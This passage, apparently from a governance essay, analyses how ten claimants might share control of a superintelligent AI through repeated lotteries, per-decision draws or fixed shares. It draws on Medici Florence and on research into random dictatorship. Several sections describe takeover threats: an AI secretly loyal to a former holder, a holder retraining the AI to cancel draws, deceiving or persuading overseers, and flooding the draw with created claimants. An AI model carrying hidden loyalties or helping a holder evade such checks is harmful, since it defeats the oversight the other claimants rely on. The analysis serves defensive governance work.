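Richer or more capable men might have held more offices. The lottery offers a way to rule this out for the earliest period, because chance decided how often a man's name was drawn. When Belloc and colleagues used only the differences in office-holding that resulted from the draws, the gain per term fell to about 0.1 places. Office therefore seems to have brought little or no wealth before the Medici, although the margin of error allows for a gain of two places.

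The same method doesn't work for the later periods, because by then the Medici had biased the draws. Belloc and colleagues instead controlled for each man's wealth at the previous assessment. The gain per term stayed at about 2 places among the 200 men they could follow to 1457, but fell from 3.5 to 2.3 among the 280 they could follow to 1480. Earlier wealth thus explains part of the later pattern, but probably not all of it.

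Loan records suggest that the regime enriched its supporters partly by paying them more interest on their loans to the city. Before 1434, the city paid the Medici faction and other lenders about the same rate. In 1440 and 1441, it paid the faction about 5 percentage points more. The sample is small, with 159 loans from 28 lenders over the whole period, but Belloc and colleagues judge that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

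They also estimate the total cost. An extra term was associated with about 17% more wealth, and they assume that a third of this came from exploiting public office. With 150 places a year and an average fortune of 4,785 florins, that makes about 40,700 florins a year. They put this at between 5.8% and 22.6% of what the city raised in forced loans, depending on the year, though their introduction gives 2.75% to 10.6% of all direct taxes. These figures are rough at best, because they depend directly on the assumed third.

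The lottery had produced roughly 600 two-month governments by 1434. If the Medici takeover was the only failure in that time, the risk per government was about 1 in 600. One city is not enough to establish a rate, but the case shows how a small risk can add up when terms are short. It also shows that the model above leaves out takeovers by someone other than the temporary holder. Cosimo was a creditor on whom the holders depended, so the ten would also have to guard against whoever supplied the AI's chips, electricity or engineers.

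The Medici dominated Florence for 60 years. Their power depended on money from their bank, which declined after Cosimo died in 1464, and on supporters who could change sides. In 1494, Cosimo's great-grandson Piero made disastrous concessions to the king of France. The city's high officials turned against him, and he had no formal power to resist them, so he went into exile. The Medici had kept the old institutions, which helped hide their control but also left the city a way to end it. The holder of a superintelligent AI might depend on neither money nor human supporters, so the holder could stay entrenched for much longer.

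After Piero was expelled, the new regime, with a council of more than 3,000 members, suspended the draws in 1495 and had electors choose officials instead. In 1502, hoping for more stability, it gave the leading place in the Signoria to one man for life. A series of redraws can therefore end because people tire of instability, even if no holder seizes power.

### Ways to keep control of an AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to seize power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). As MacAskill summarises their analysis in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, they identify three dangers:

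- AI systems could be loyal to an individual leader instead of to an institution.
- AI systems could have secret loyalties that nobody else can detect.
- A small group could have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, cyber-warfare or developing weapons.

The prize in a control draw is an AI that does what the holder wants, so after the draw it would normally be loyal to one person. Unless somebody has built in an exception, A could tell the AI to cancel the next draw.

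If the AI were secretly loyal to A, A could keep control while appearing to give it up. A could step down on time and B could win a fair draw, but the AI taking B's orders would still serve A whenever it mattered. This would resemble Florence under Cosimo, except that A would secretly control the AI instead of the bags. Exclusive access could have a similar effect if A kept a copy of the AI, or its best weapons, after leaving.

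For control to change hands, B must therefore gain the ability to inspect, retrain and replace the AI, as well as the right to give it orders, and A must lose both. Someone also has to carry out the transfer. If a team of engineers changes the AI's goals at the start of each term, they are in much the same position as the *accoppiatori* who filled and kept the bags.

MacAskill lists several defences. Laws could require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. AI systems could be tested thoroughly for hidden loyalties, and strong security could limit even senior executives' access. Armed forces could buy AI from several suppliers, and more than one branch of government could oversee its use. Developers could be required to disclose enough for outsiders to notice a threat.

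Many of these defences depend on courts, rival firms and independent officials who can still act. The ten-way case has only one AI that matters, so the ten could not rely on a second supplier. An AI trained to refuse to cancel the draw would help only if the holder could not retrain it. The other nine would need some control over the AI's goals even during A's term, so A would have less than full control.

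Suppose the AI would let A change its rules about the draw only if at least six of the other nine agreed. If A had a 30% chance of winning over each of them, and their decisions were independent, A would have about a 2.5% chance of success. But if whatever persuaded one would persuade them all, A's chance would be 30%. An AI that could out-argue or deceive anyone would make it more likely that they would all be persuaded together. The nine would be safer if they relied on different advisers and A could not use the AI to lobby them.

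Outside suppliers might give the nine another way to put pressure on the holder. MacAskill notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan provide essential parts of the supply chain for advanced chips. He expects this to give them substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion, when AI begins to improve itself very quickly. A holder who still needed their chips would have a reason to leave on time. The pressure would disappear once the AI could build its own factories, so it might protect the first handover but not the fifth.

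### Irreversible acts during a term

A could also leave on time, hand over an honest AI, and still keep most of what matters. A could do this by distributing star systems, but MacAskill points out that resources within the solar system could be enough. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that used a temporary technological lead to claim those resources could outgrow all the others without attacking anyone. If A did this during a ten-year term, B would inherit an AI that no longer gave its holder the most power.

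Adding claimants could also skew the draw. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists the large-scale design of new beings among the developments that could have extremely lasting effects. Suppose new adults may join the draw, and A creates 90 who share A's aims. A's side would then have 91 of the 100 tickets. With an equal chance for each ticket, it would have a 91% chance of winning without tampering with the draw. The Medici had influenced the lottery similarly, by deciding whose names went into the bags.

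A ban on everything that later holders could not undo would stop the AI from doing almost anything, since even a new medicine changes who lives and has children. A workable ban would have to be limited to particular kinds of action, such as claiming resources beyond the Earth, creating new claimants or harming existing ones, and allow these only with the consent of most of the other claimants.

MacAskill's proposals for space could serve as a model. They include bans on owning certain resources, a requirement for multilateral approval, and agreements that take effect only when the space economy reaches 1% the size of the Earth's. People can accept a threshold like this before anyone knows who will gain from breaking it. But it has to apply early enough, because a holder who has already passed it may be too strong to restrain.

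These limits would also delay some good things. If A could have used energy from space to end poverty within a year, waiting for consent would keep people poor for longer. The ten would have to weigh that harm against the chance that one holder's actions would make all the later draws pointless.

### An AI that enforces the next draw

If the main danger is an AI that obeys the holder too completely, the ten could build one that obeys the holder in everything except the draw. MacAskill describes how decision-makers could align an AI to enforce a constitution and then give it the power to do so. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people with conflicting values could make a compromise binding this way, because with an AI designed to uphold their agreement, they would not have to rely on one another's promises. The ten's agreement might require a draw every ten years, after which the winner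 receives full access to the AI and the previous holder loses it.

Such an enforcer would replace a risk that recurs at every handover with one that the ten face mostly at the beginning. Suppose it has a 25% chance of containing a hidden flaw that ends the draws, and otherwise works perfectly. With no enforcer and a 10% risk of entrenchment per term, the chance that somebody has entrenched themselves reaches 27% after three terms. Even this unreliable enforcer would be the better choice for a series of three or more terms.

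The comparison is less favourable if the flaw is more likely to benefit one claimant than another. If J's engineers built the enforcer and gave it a secret loyalty to J, J would get almost all of the 25%. All ten claimants would need to be able to test the system, and even then they might miss a well-hidden loyalty.

A reliable enforcer would raise a different problem, because it could make the lottery itself permanent. If everyone wanted to replace the lottery with elections or share control after 50 years, an AI whose goal was to hold the next draw would stop them.

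A permanent series of draws among the same ten claimants would also be a kind of lock-in. Control would keep passing among them, but it would never serve any aims other than theirs.

Having an enforcer is still no worse than having none, because without one the draws would probably end eventually in permanent control by a single claimant, which would narrow the range of values much further. Finnveden and colleagues think some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from becoming locked in. They suggest that an institution could resist all change except from a few sources that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

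For the ten, this would mean letting the enforcer accept changes to the draw under strict conditions. They need to be strict because J could abolish the lottery through any procedure meant to replace it with something better. The enforcer would add no protection if the current holder could make the change alone, but J could block every improvement if all ten had to agree.

A delay might work better than either. Suppose a change took effect only if two different holders approved it in successive terms. J would approve a change in J's own favour, but the next holder would usually refuse. If J could get a change approved half the time during J's own term, and the next holder had a 1% chance of confirming it, J's chance of success for each term J held would fall from 50% to 0.5%. This assumes that J could not bribe or threaten the next holder in advance, which depends on the limits on what holders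 may do during their terms.

The enforcer would also have to judge whether people really wanted a change. A holder with a superintelligent AI might persuade nearly everyone to support permanent rule, and their agreement could look exactly like the result of free discussion. If the enforcer accepted every large majority, it would let the holder stay in control permanently, but rejecting them all would block real reforms. A delay would help with this problem too, because a holder who had manipulated public opinion would have to leave before the second vote, and people would have a term under someone else to change their minds.

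## Replacing one draw for control with many small draws or fixed shares

Even with fixed terms and an AI that enforces them, only one claimant is in control at a time. If the ten claimants can't agree on what the AI should serve, they might still share control by drawing lots for each of its decisions or by giving each claimant a fixed share of the resources the AI controls.

### What division would destroy

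In the Gospel of John, the four soldiers who crucify Jesus divide his clothes into four parts and take one each. His coat has no seam, so they cast lots for it instead of tearing it. Elster considers this a clear case of drawing lots for a good because dividing it would reduce its value. Military service is a modern example, since it is often more efficient for half of an age group to serve for two years than for everyone to serve for one.

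The soldiers cast lots only for the coat and divided the other clothes. One draw for control of everything an AI does treats every part of that control as indivisible, like the coat. The table gives a rough guess at which parts would suffer from being divided.

| Part of control | Likely effect of dividing it among ten claimants |
|---|---|
| Security against theft and tampering | One careless claimant could expose the whole system |
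| Rules on weapons and on building rival AIs | One claimant's exemption could endanger everyone |
| The AI's basic goals | Conflicting goals might cancel out or make its behaviour erratic |
| Computing power, energy and materials | Little loss, unless a project needs more than one share |
| Rules for separate regions | Little loss if the effects stay within each region |
| Separate decisions | Little loss if each decision makes sense without the others |

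People sometimes agree about the parts that are hardest to divide. A wants growth and C wants religious law, but neither wants a thief to steal the AI, so they could probably agree on a single security policy without a lottery. Lotteries are most useful for questions that are both indivisible and contested, such as whether the AI should keep improving itself.

Even the AI's goals may be less of an obstacle to dividing control than they seem, because an AI could pursue the single goal "use each claimant's resources as that claimant wishes" for ten people who want very different things. This goal works badly for aims that concern what other people do. If one claimant wants nobody to mistreat animals, protecting them in a tenth of the world would leave most of that aim unmet. A claimant who wants everyone to follow the same law would need the other nine to follow it too.

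### A draw for every decision

The AI could divide control by picking a claimant at random for each decision and doing what that claimant would want. If it makes a million equally important and independent decisions, each of the ten claimants can expect to direct 100,000 of them, or 10%. The formula for repeated lotteries gives a standard deviation of 300 decisions, or 0.03 percentage points. Nobody holds control between decisions, so nobody has to give it back. But the ten would have to guard the program that draws the names as carefully as Florence needed to guard its bags.

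The ten could instead vote on each decision. If six of them always voted together, the other four would never get their way, whereas a separate draw for each decision would give those four 40% of the decisions. But J, as a lone fanatic, would never win a majority vote, and the draws would let J direct about 100,000 decisions. The draws are therefore safe only if no single decision can do great harm.

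Results also become much less equal if some decisions matter more than others or have to go together.

| Decisions | Effective number of draws | Standard deviation of each claimant's share |
|---|---|---|
| A million equal, independent decisions | 1,000,000 | 0.03 percentage points |
| The same decisions in 100 equal projects, with one claimant directing each project | 100 | 3 percentage points |
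| A million decisions, one of which carries half the total stakes | About 4 | 15 percentage points |
| One decision that settles all the others | 1 | 30 percentage points |

The last row describes a permanent control draw. One could also happen by accident, depending on what counts as a single decision. If one decision were whose wishes the AI should follow from now on, and A were drawn to make it, that draw would replace the rest of the million. The rules would have to exclude any decision about the draw itself.

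Grouping decisions into projects makes shares less equal, but without grouping, the AI might finish very little. Suppose a dam takes ten decisions, and one of ten claimants wants it while the other nine would each cancel it. If the AI draws one of the ten names at random for each decision, the claimant who wants the dam has a 1 in 10 billion chance of getting it built. A claimant who wants to demolish an existing dam may need to win only one draw. Separate draws therefore favour aims that one decision can achieve, and these will often be destructive. Letting one claimant direct a whole project corrects this, but longer projects make the arrangement more like taking turns in control.

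### Why the draws must be independent

Jain and colleagues defend lotteries for jobs and medical treatment partly because separate decisions can all go against the same people. More than 60 of the 100 largest US companies use hiring tools from a single vendor, so an applicant who ranks low at one company may rank low at many others. Early rejections can also lead to later ones. For example, poor access to health care can lower a patient's life expectancy, and an algorithm may then give her lower priority for treatment. Jain and colleagues track this with the systemic exclusion rate, the proportion of people whom every decision-maker turns down.

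Suppose ten employers can each interview a quarter of the same equally qualified applicants. If all ten use the same ranking, 75% of the applicants get no interview anywhere. If each employer holds its own lottery, only about 6% (0.75¹⁰) get none. A single lottery shared by all ten gives every applicant an equal chance, but 75% still get no interview because the same people lose at every employer.

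A single draw for permanent control is like the shared lottery because one random result settles every later question and leaves nine of the ten claimants with no say in any of them.

Employers who use a partial lottery may sacrifice little in the quality of the candidates they choose. Jain and colleagues simulated decision-makers who each gave half their places to the people with the strongest claims and filled the rest by weighted lottery among those near the cut-off. When a quarter of people could be selected and most claims were of middling strength, this reduced the expected benefit to the decision-maker by about 2%. With more than two decision-makers, it reduced the exclusion rate by more than 20%. In Swiss data on unemployed people, a similar lottery for places on support programmes reduced accuracy in selecting those most at risk of long-term unemployment by only 0.8%.

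These results only partly apply to the ten claimants. Choosing at random among people near the cut-off loses little partly because an algorithm's predictions about them are often wrong anyway. But the disagreement among A, B and C is about values, not prediction errors. A job also gives the successful applicant no power over the others, whereas each decision the AI makes for A may affect all ten claimants and everyone else.

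Jain and colleagues also reject lotteries for criminal trials, because a court should judge each defendant on her own case, not by comparison with others. If an AI drew a claimant for each trial and applied that claimant's rules, it could acquit one person under A's rules and convict another of the same act under C's. The claimants would have equal influence in the long run, but the two defendants would have good reason to complain. The ten would therefore need one fixed set of rules for criminal trials, just as they need one security policy.

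### One model in place of the lottery

The ten might not need to draw names, since a single fixed model can match the average effects of a random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove this for an AI that repeatedly chooses between two options. The options have measurable features, such as effects on living standards and on animals, and people weigh these features differently.

The central idea is a model's impact. For each decision, let *α* be the list of differences between the first option's features and the second's, and let *p* be the model's probability of choosing the first option. The impact is the average of *α* × (*p* − ½) over all the decisions the model will face. It measures how much of each feature the model delivers compared with choosing by coin toss. A's benefit is the sum of the numbers in the impact, each multiplied by the weight A gives that feature. Two models with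 the same impact are therefore equally good for everyone on average, even if they behave differently in particular cases.

The expected impact of a random dictatorship is the average of the impacts of everyone's ideal models, weighted by each person's chance of winning. A single model can match this average because the impacts that models can achieve form a convex set (any average of two is also in the set), apart from some extreme points that models can approach but not reach.

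An example with two claimants, A and B, shows what this achieves. Half of the AI's decisions are contested, with one option that promotes growth and another that protects animals. A prefers the first by 2 units, and B prefers the second by 2 units. The other half are choices between a reliable service and an unreliable one, and both claimants prefer the reliable one by 1 unit.

| | A's ideal model | B's ideal model | Fair draw between the two models | One compromise model |
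|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing growth in a contested decision | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of choosing the reliable service | 100% | 100% | 100% | Just under 100% |
| A's average benefit per decision | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 expected | Just under 0.25 |
| B's average benefit per decision | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 expected | Just under 0.25 |

Under A's ideal model, for instance, A's benefit is ½ × 2 × (1 − ½) from contested decisions plus ½ × 1 × (1 − ½) from the others, for a total of 0.75. The compromise model falls slightly short because models of this kind never choose an option with probability 1.

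A and B have the same prospects whether they hold the draw or use the compromise model. But the draw leaves one of them with 0.75 and the other with −0.25, while the compromise model gives each close to 0.25 if it makes many decisions. The compromise model is therefore as fair as the draw ex ante and much fairer ex post. Drawing A or B afresh for each decision would have the same expected impact and even out in the same way. Neither method helps if everything depends on a single contested decision, because the compromise model would then settle that decision with a coin toss.

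A single model can match the lottery's overall impact but differ from it on individual decisions. Suppose A has 70% of the tickets, all decisions are contested, and half of them matter three times as much as the rest. If the AI drew a name for each decision, A would expect to win 70% of each kind. A single model with the same overall impact would side with A in about 59% of the minor decisions and 74% of the major ones, because these models choose more decisively when more is at stake.

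Developers may already be doing something like this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people compare pairs of AI responses and developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if developers pool these comparisons without regard to who made them, and training and use involve the same mix of questions, the model has the same impact as one that picks a random labeller for each question and answers as that person would choose. If all the labellers judge perfectly consistently and each person's share of the labels is the same for every kind of question, this is equivalent to a random dictatorship. Whoever recruits the labellers then sets each group's chance of determining an answer, because that chance equals the group's share of the labels.

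### What the single model leaves out

The theorem requires each claimant's utility to be a sum across features and decisions. More detailed features can capture more complicated preferences, but if they omit something a claimant cares about, the guarantee holds only approximately. C's wish for a law that everyone follows without exception fits this requirement badly, because the value of enforcing the law in one case depends on what happens in all the others. Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that the developer knows, at least roughly, which decisions the model will face, which is a strong assumption for a superintelligent AI that may operate for centuries.

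A random dictatorship also ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose nine claimants would each gain 1 if a decision went their way, while B would lose 1,000. The nine would get their way in 90% of draws. Compared with tossing a coin, the expected change in total welfare is (0.9 − 0.5) × (9 − 1,000), or about −396. Always siding with B would give about +496. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how far a random dictatorship can fall short of the best total, and a single model with the same impact has the same defect.

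The AI has to accept some of this defect to keep claimants honest, because if it gave more weight to stronger preferences, every claimant would have a reason to exaggerate. The defect may also be less serious in practice. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their methods on people's real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and traffic dilemmas. Random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best achievable welfare in all four.

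Some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data still did worse than they would have done with a coin-tossing model. This was true under random dictatorship, standard training and the model that maximised total welfare. Guaranteeing each person a minimum benefit prevented these losses but lowered the average. The ten could set a similar minimum, but it would not be much protection, because B could do as well as a coin toss between two options and still be badly off if both were terrible for B.

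### A sure share or a chance of everything

B would do better in that example if B could trade influence over matters B hardly cares about for a veto on this one. Fixed shares make such trades easier. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a future in which most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of society, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible throughout the universe. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other reachable galaxy, both would get nearly everything they wanted.

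People with different values can sometimes use the same resources too. If some claimants care only about bliss and others mainly about wisdom, they could create a society whose members are both happy and wise. Forethought also points out that people with similar values may gain less from a deal. Two groups who want the universe to worship different gods have little to offer each other, but either could make a good bargain with someone who cares about the environment.

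Some resources, such as power stations or star systems, come only in whole units, and their number may not divide equally among the claimants. In *Dividing the indivisible*, Wintein and Heilmann recommend that philosophers of fairness borrow from apportionment, the mathematics of allotting parliamentary seats, instead of relying on weighted lotteries. If ten claimants with equal claims have 1,004 star systems to divide, each can have 100, and like the soldiers, they need to draw lots only for the four they can't divide equally.

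MacAskill argues, in a piece published by Forethought, that 80% of a very large pie is better than an 80% chance of all of it. This is also a reason to divide resources among the ten, but how strong a reason depends on what each claimant wants. In the table, having everything is worth 1 and having nothing is worth 0.

| What the claimant wants | Value of a certain tenth | Value of a 10% chance of everything |
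|---|---|---|
| Enough for some limited purpose, which a twentieth would cover | 1 | 0.1 |
| As much as possible, with each extra bit counting for less (square root) | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| As much as possible, with every bit counting equally | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The whole, and nothing less | 0 | 0.1 |

MacAskill prefers the certain share because he expects superintelligence to create enormous abundance. This reason is convincing for anyone who wants comfort, health or security, which a small part of such wealth would provide. But *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that great wealth might change what people want. Once they have all the comfort they can use, they may turn to aims for which every extra galaxy counts as much as the last. They would then be in the third row, where the certain share has no advantage. The ten would therefore probably find it easier to agree on shares before they become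 rich.

C wants a worldwide religious law, so C belongs in the last row and would rather enter the draw. The other nine could reply that C is asking them to risk losing everything so that C has a chance to rule them. If C's claim is only equal to theirs, it is hard to see why C's preference for a gamble should decide the matter.

Claimants who fear what others would do with their shares have a stronger objection. A draw leaves J with nothing 90% of the time, while fixed shares guarantee J a tenth of the resources. If J needs only 1% of the resources to keep and torture a captive population, fixed shares make that outcome certain, while a draw makes it 10% likely. If J needs more than half of the resources to overpower the others, fixed shares remove that danger, while a draw leaves a 10% chance of it.

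J could also use a share to make threats. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of someone who doesn't care about animals and threatens to mistreat them unless a person who does care hands over resources. On many moral views, using even a small part of all resources to carry out such threats could destroy most of the future's value. The people with the best values might also lose the most, because they would be least willing to make threats themselves. Forethought isn't sure that all groups would accept a legal system strong enough to prevent such threats.

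### Shares that last for ever

Fixed shares reduce the inequality among the ten, but they can be just as permanent as a single winner's control. Forethought's collection *Better Futures* considers ways to allocate star systems, whose first owners might keep them indefinitely. Letting the first to arrive claim them would favour whoever was most powerful at the time, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. A formal plan could also go badly if its principles were mistaken. Later sales and gifts would change the distribution, but it would still depend heavily on the initial allocation.

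MacAskill does not regard permanent ownership as full lock-in, because ideas can spread even when territory doesn't change hands. Someone born in C's share might still persuade its people to give up C's law. That is less likely if C controls what they hear or can design children who will never doubt the law.

Permanent shares could also keep a dictator in power forever. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the government, police and army with the copies. An agreement that gave each of today's states a share of space, with no outside interference, could let any ruler with that technology stay in power in a similar way. Suppose J is such a ruler and 10 billion people will eventually live spread equally across the ten shares. A single draw gives J a 10% chance of ruling all 10 billion, while fixed shares give J 1 billion subjects for certain, so the expected number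 is the same. But fixed shares leave nine places where people could live free of J and perhaps help J's subjects.

Giving shares to individuals instead of rulers avoids part of this problem. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The epilogue gives each person lottery tickets for property in space, worth on average about one ten-billionth of the reachable universe. A thought experiment on the website Opper describes how such a lottery could work, with every person holding one of 10 billion tickets for each star in the Milky Way and for each distant galaxy.

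The outcome is more equal when there are more prizes. With 100 billion stars, a low estimate for the Milky Way, each person would win ten on average, and only about 1 in 22,000 would win none. If the prizes were instead a billion reachable galaxies, about 90% of people would win none. Groups could reduce the inequality by pooling their tickets beforehand and dividing whatever they won.

Trade could make holdings more unequal again. *AI 2040* lets people sell their property, and *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects that the rich could buy up other people's galaxies. Differences in wealth from before advanced AI would then last forever, leaving an underclass, though one that is rich by 2026 standards. A reader commenting on *AI 2040* doubts that there is enough money on Earth to buy more than a small minority of the tickets. That might only delay the problem, because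 people who became rich in space could buy more later. A ban on permanent sales would protect people from selling their only share too cheaply, but it would also stop exchanges that benefit both sides.

The same reader is uneasy about giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. A defender of the plan replies that it bans slavery and torture and could add a right to leave. He thinks few settlers would keep exactly the same dogma for more than a few thousand years, and that mutual tolerance has worked better than religious wars. Another reader answers that believers could ask their AI to keep them faithful and that others would copy them to show their own devotion, so a share might never change from within.

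The bans are also hard to define. *AI 2040*'s plan for space concedes that an advanced AI might need to think hard to settle what counts as torture or slavery, and the plan's defender thinks brainwashing would be even harder to rule out. A right to leave helps only people who know about it, have somewhere to go and can get there, and getting there could be difficult if J owns all the ships in a star system. Someone outside J's share would need the power to inspect it and, if necessary, intervene. Whoever had that power over one share would probably have it over all ten, so the claimants would still have to settle who controls it.
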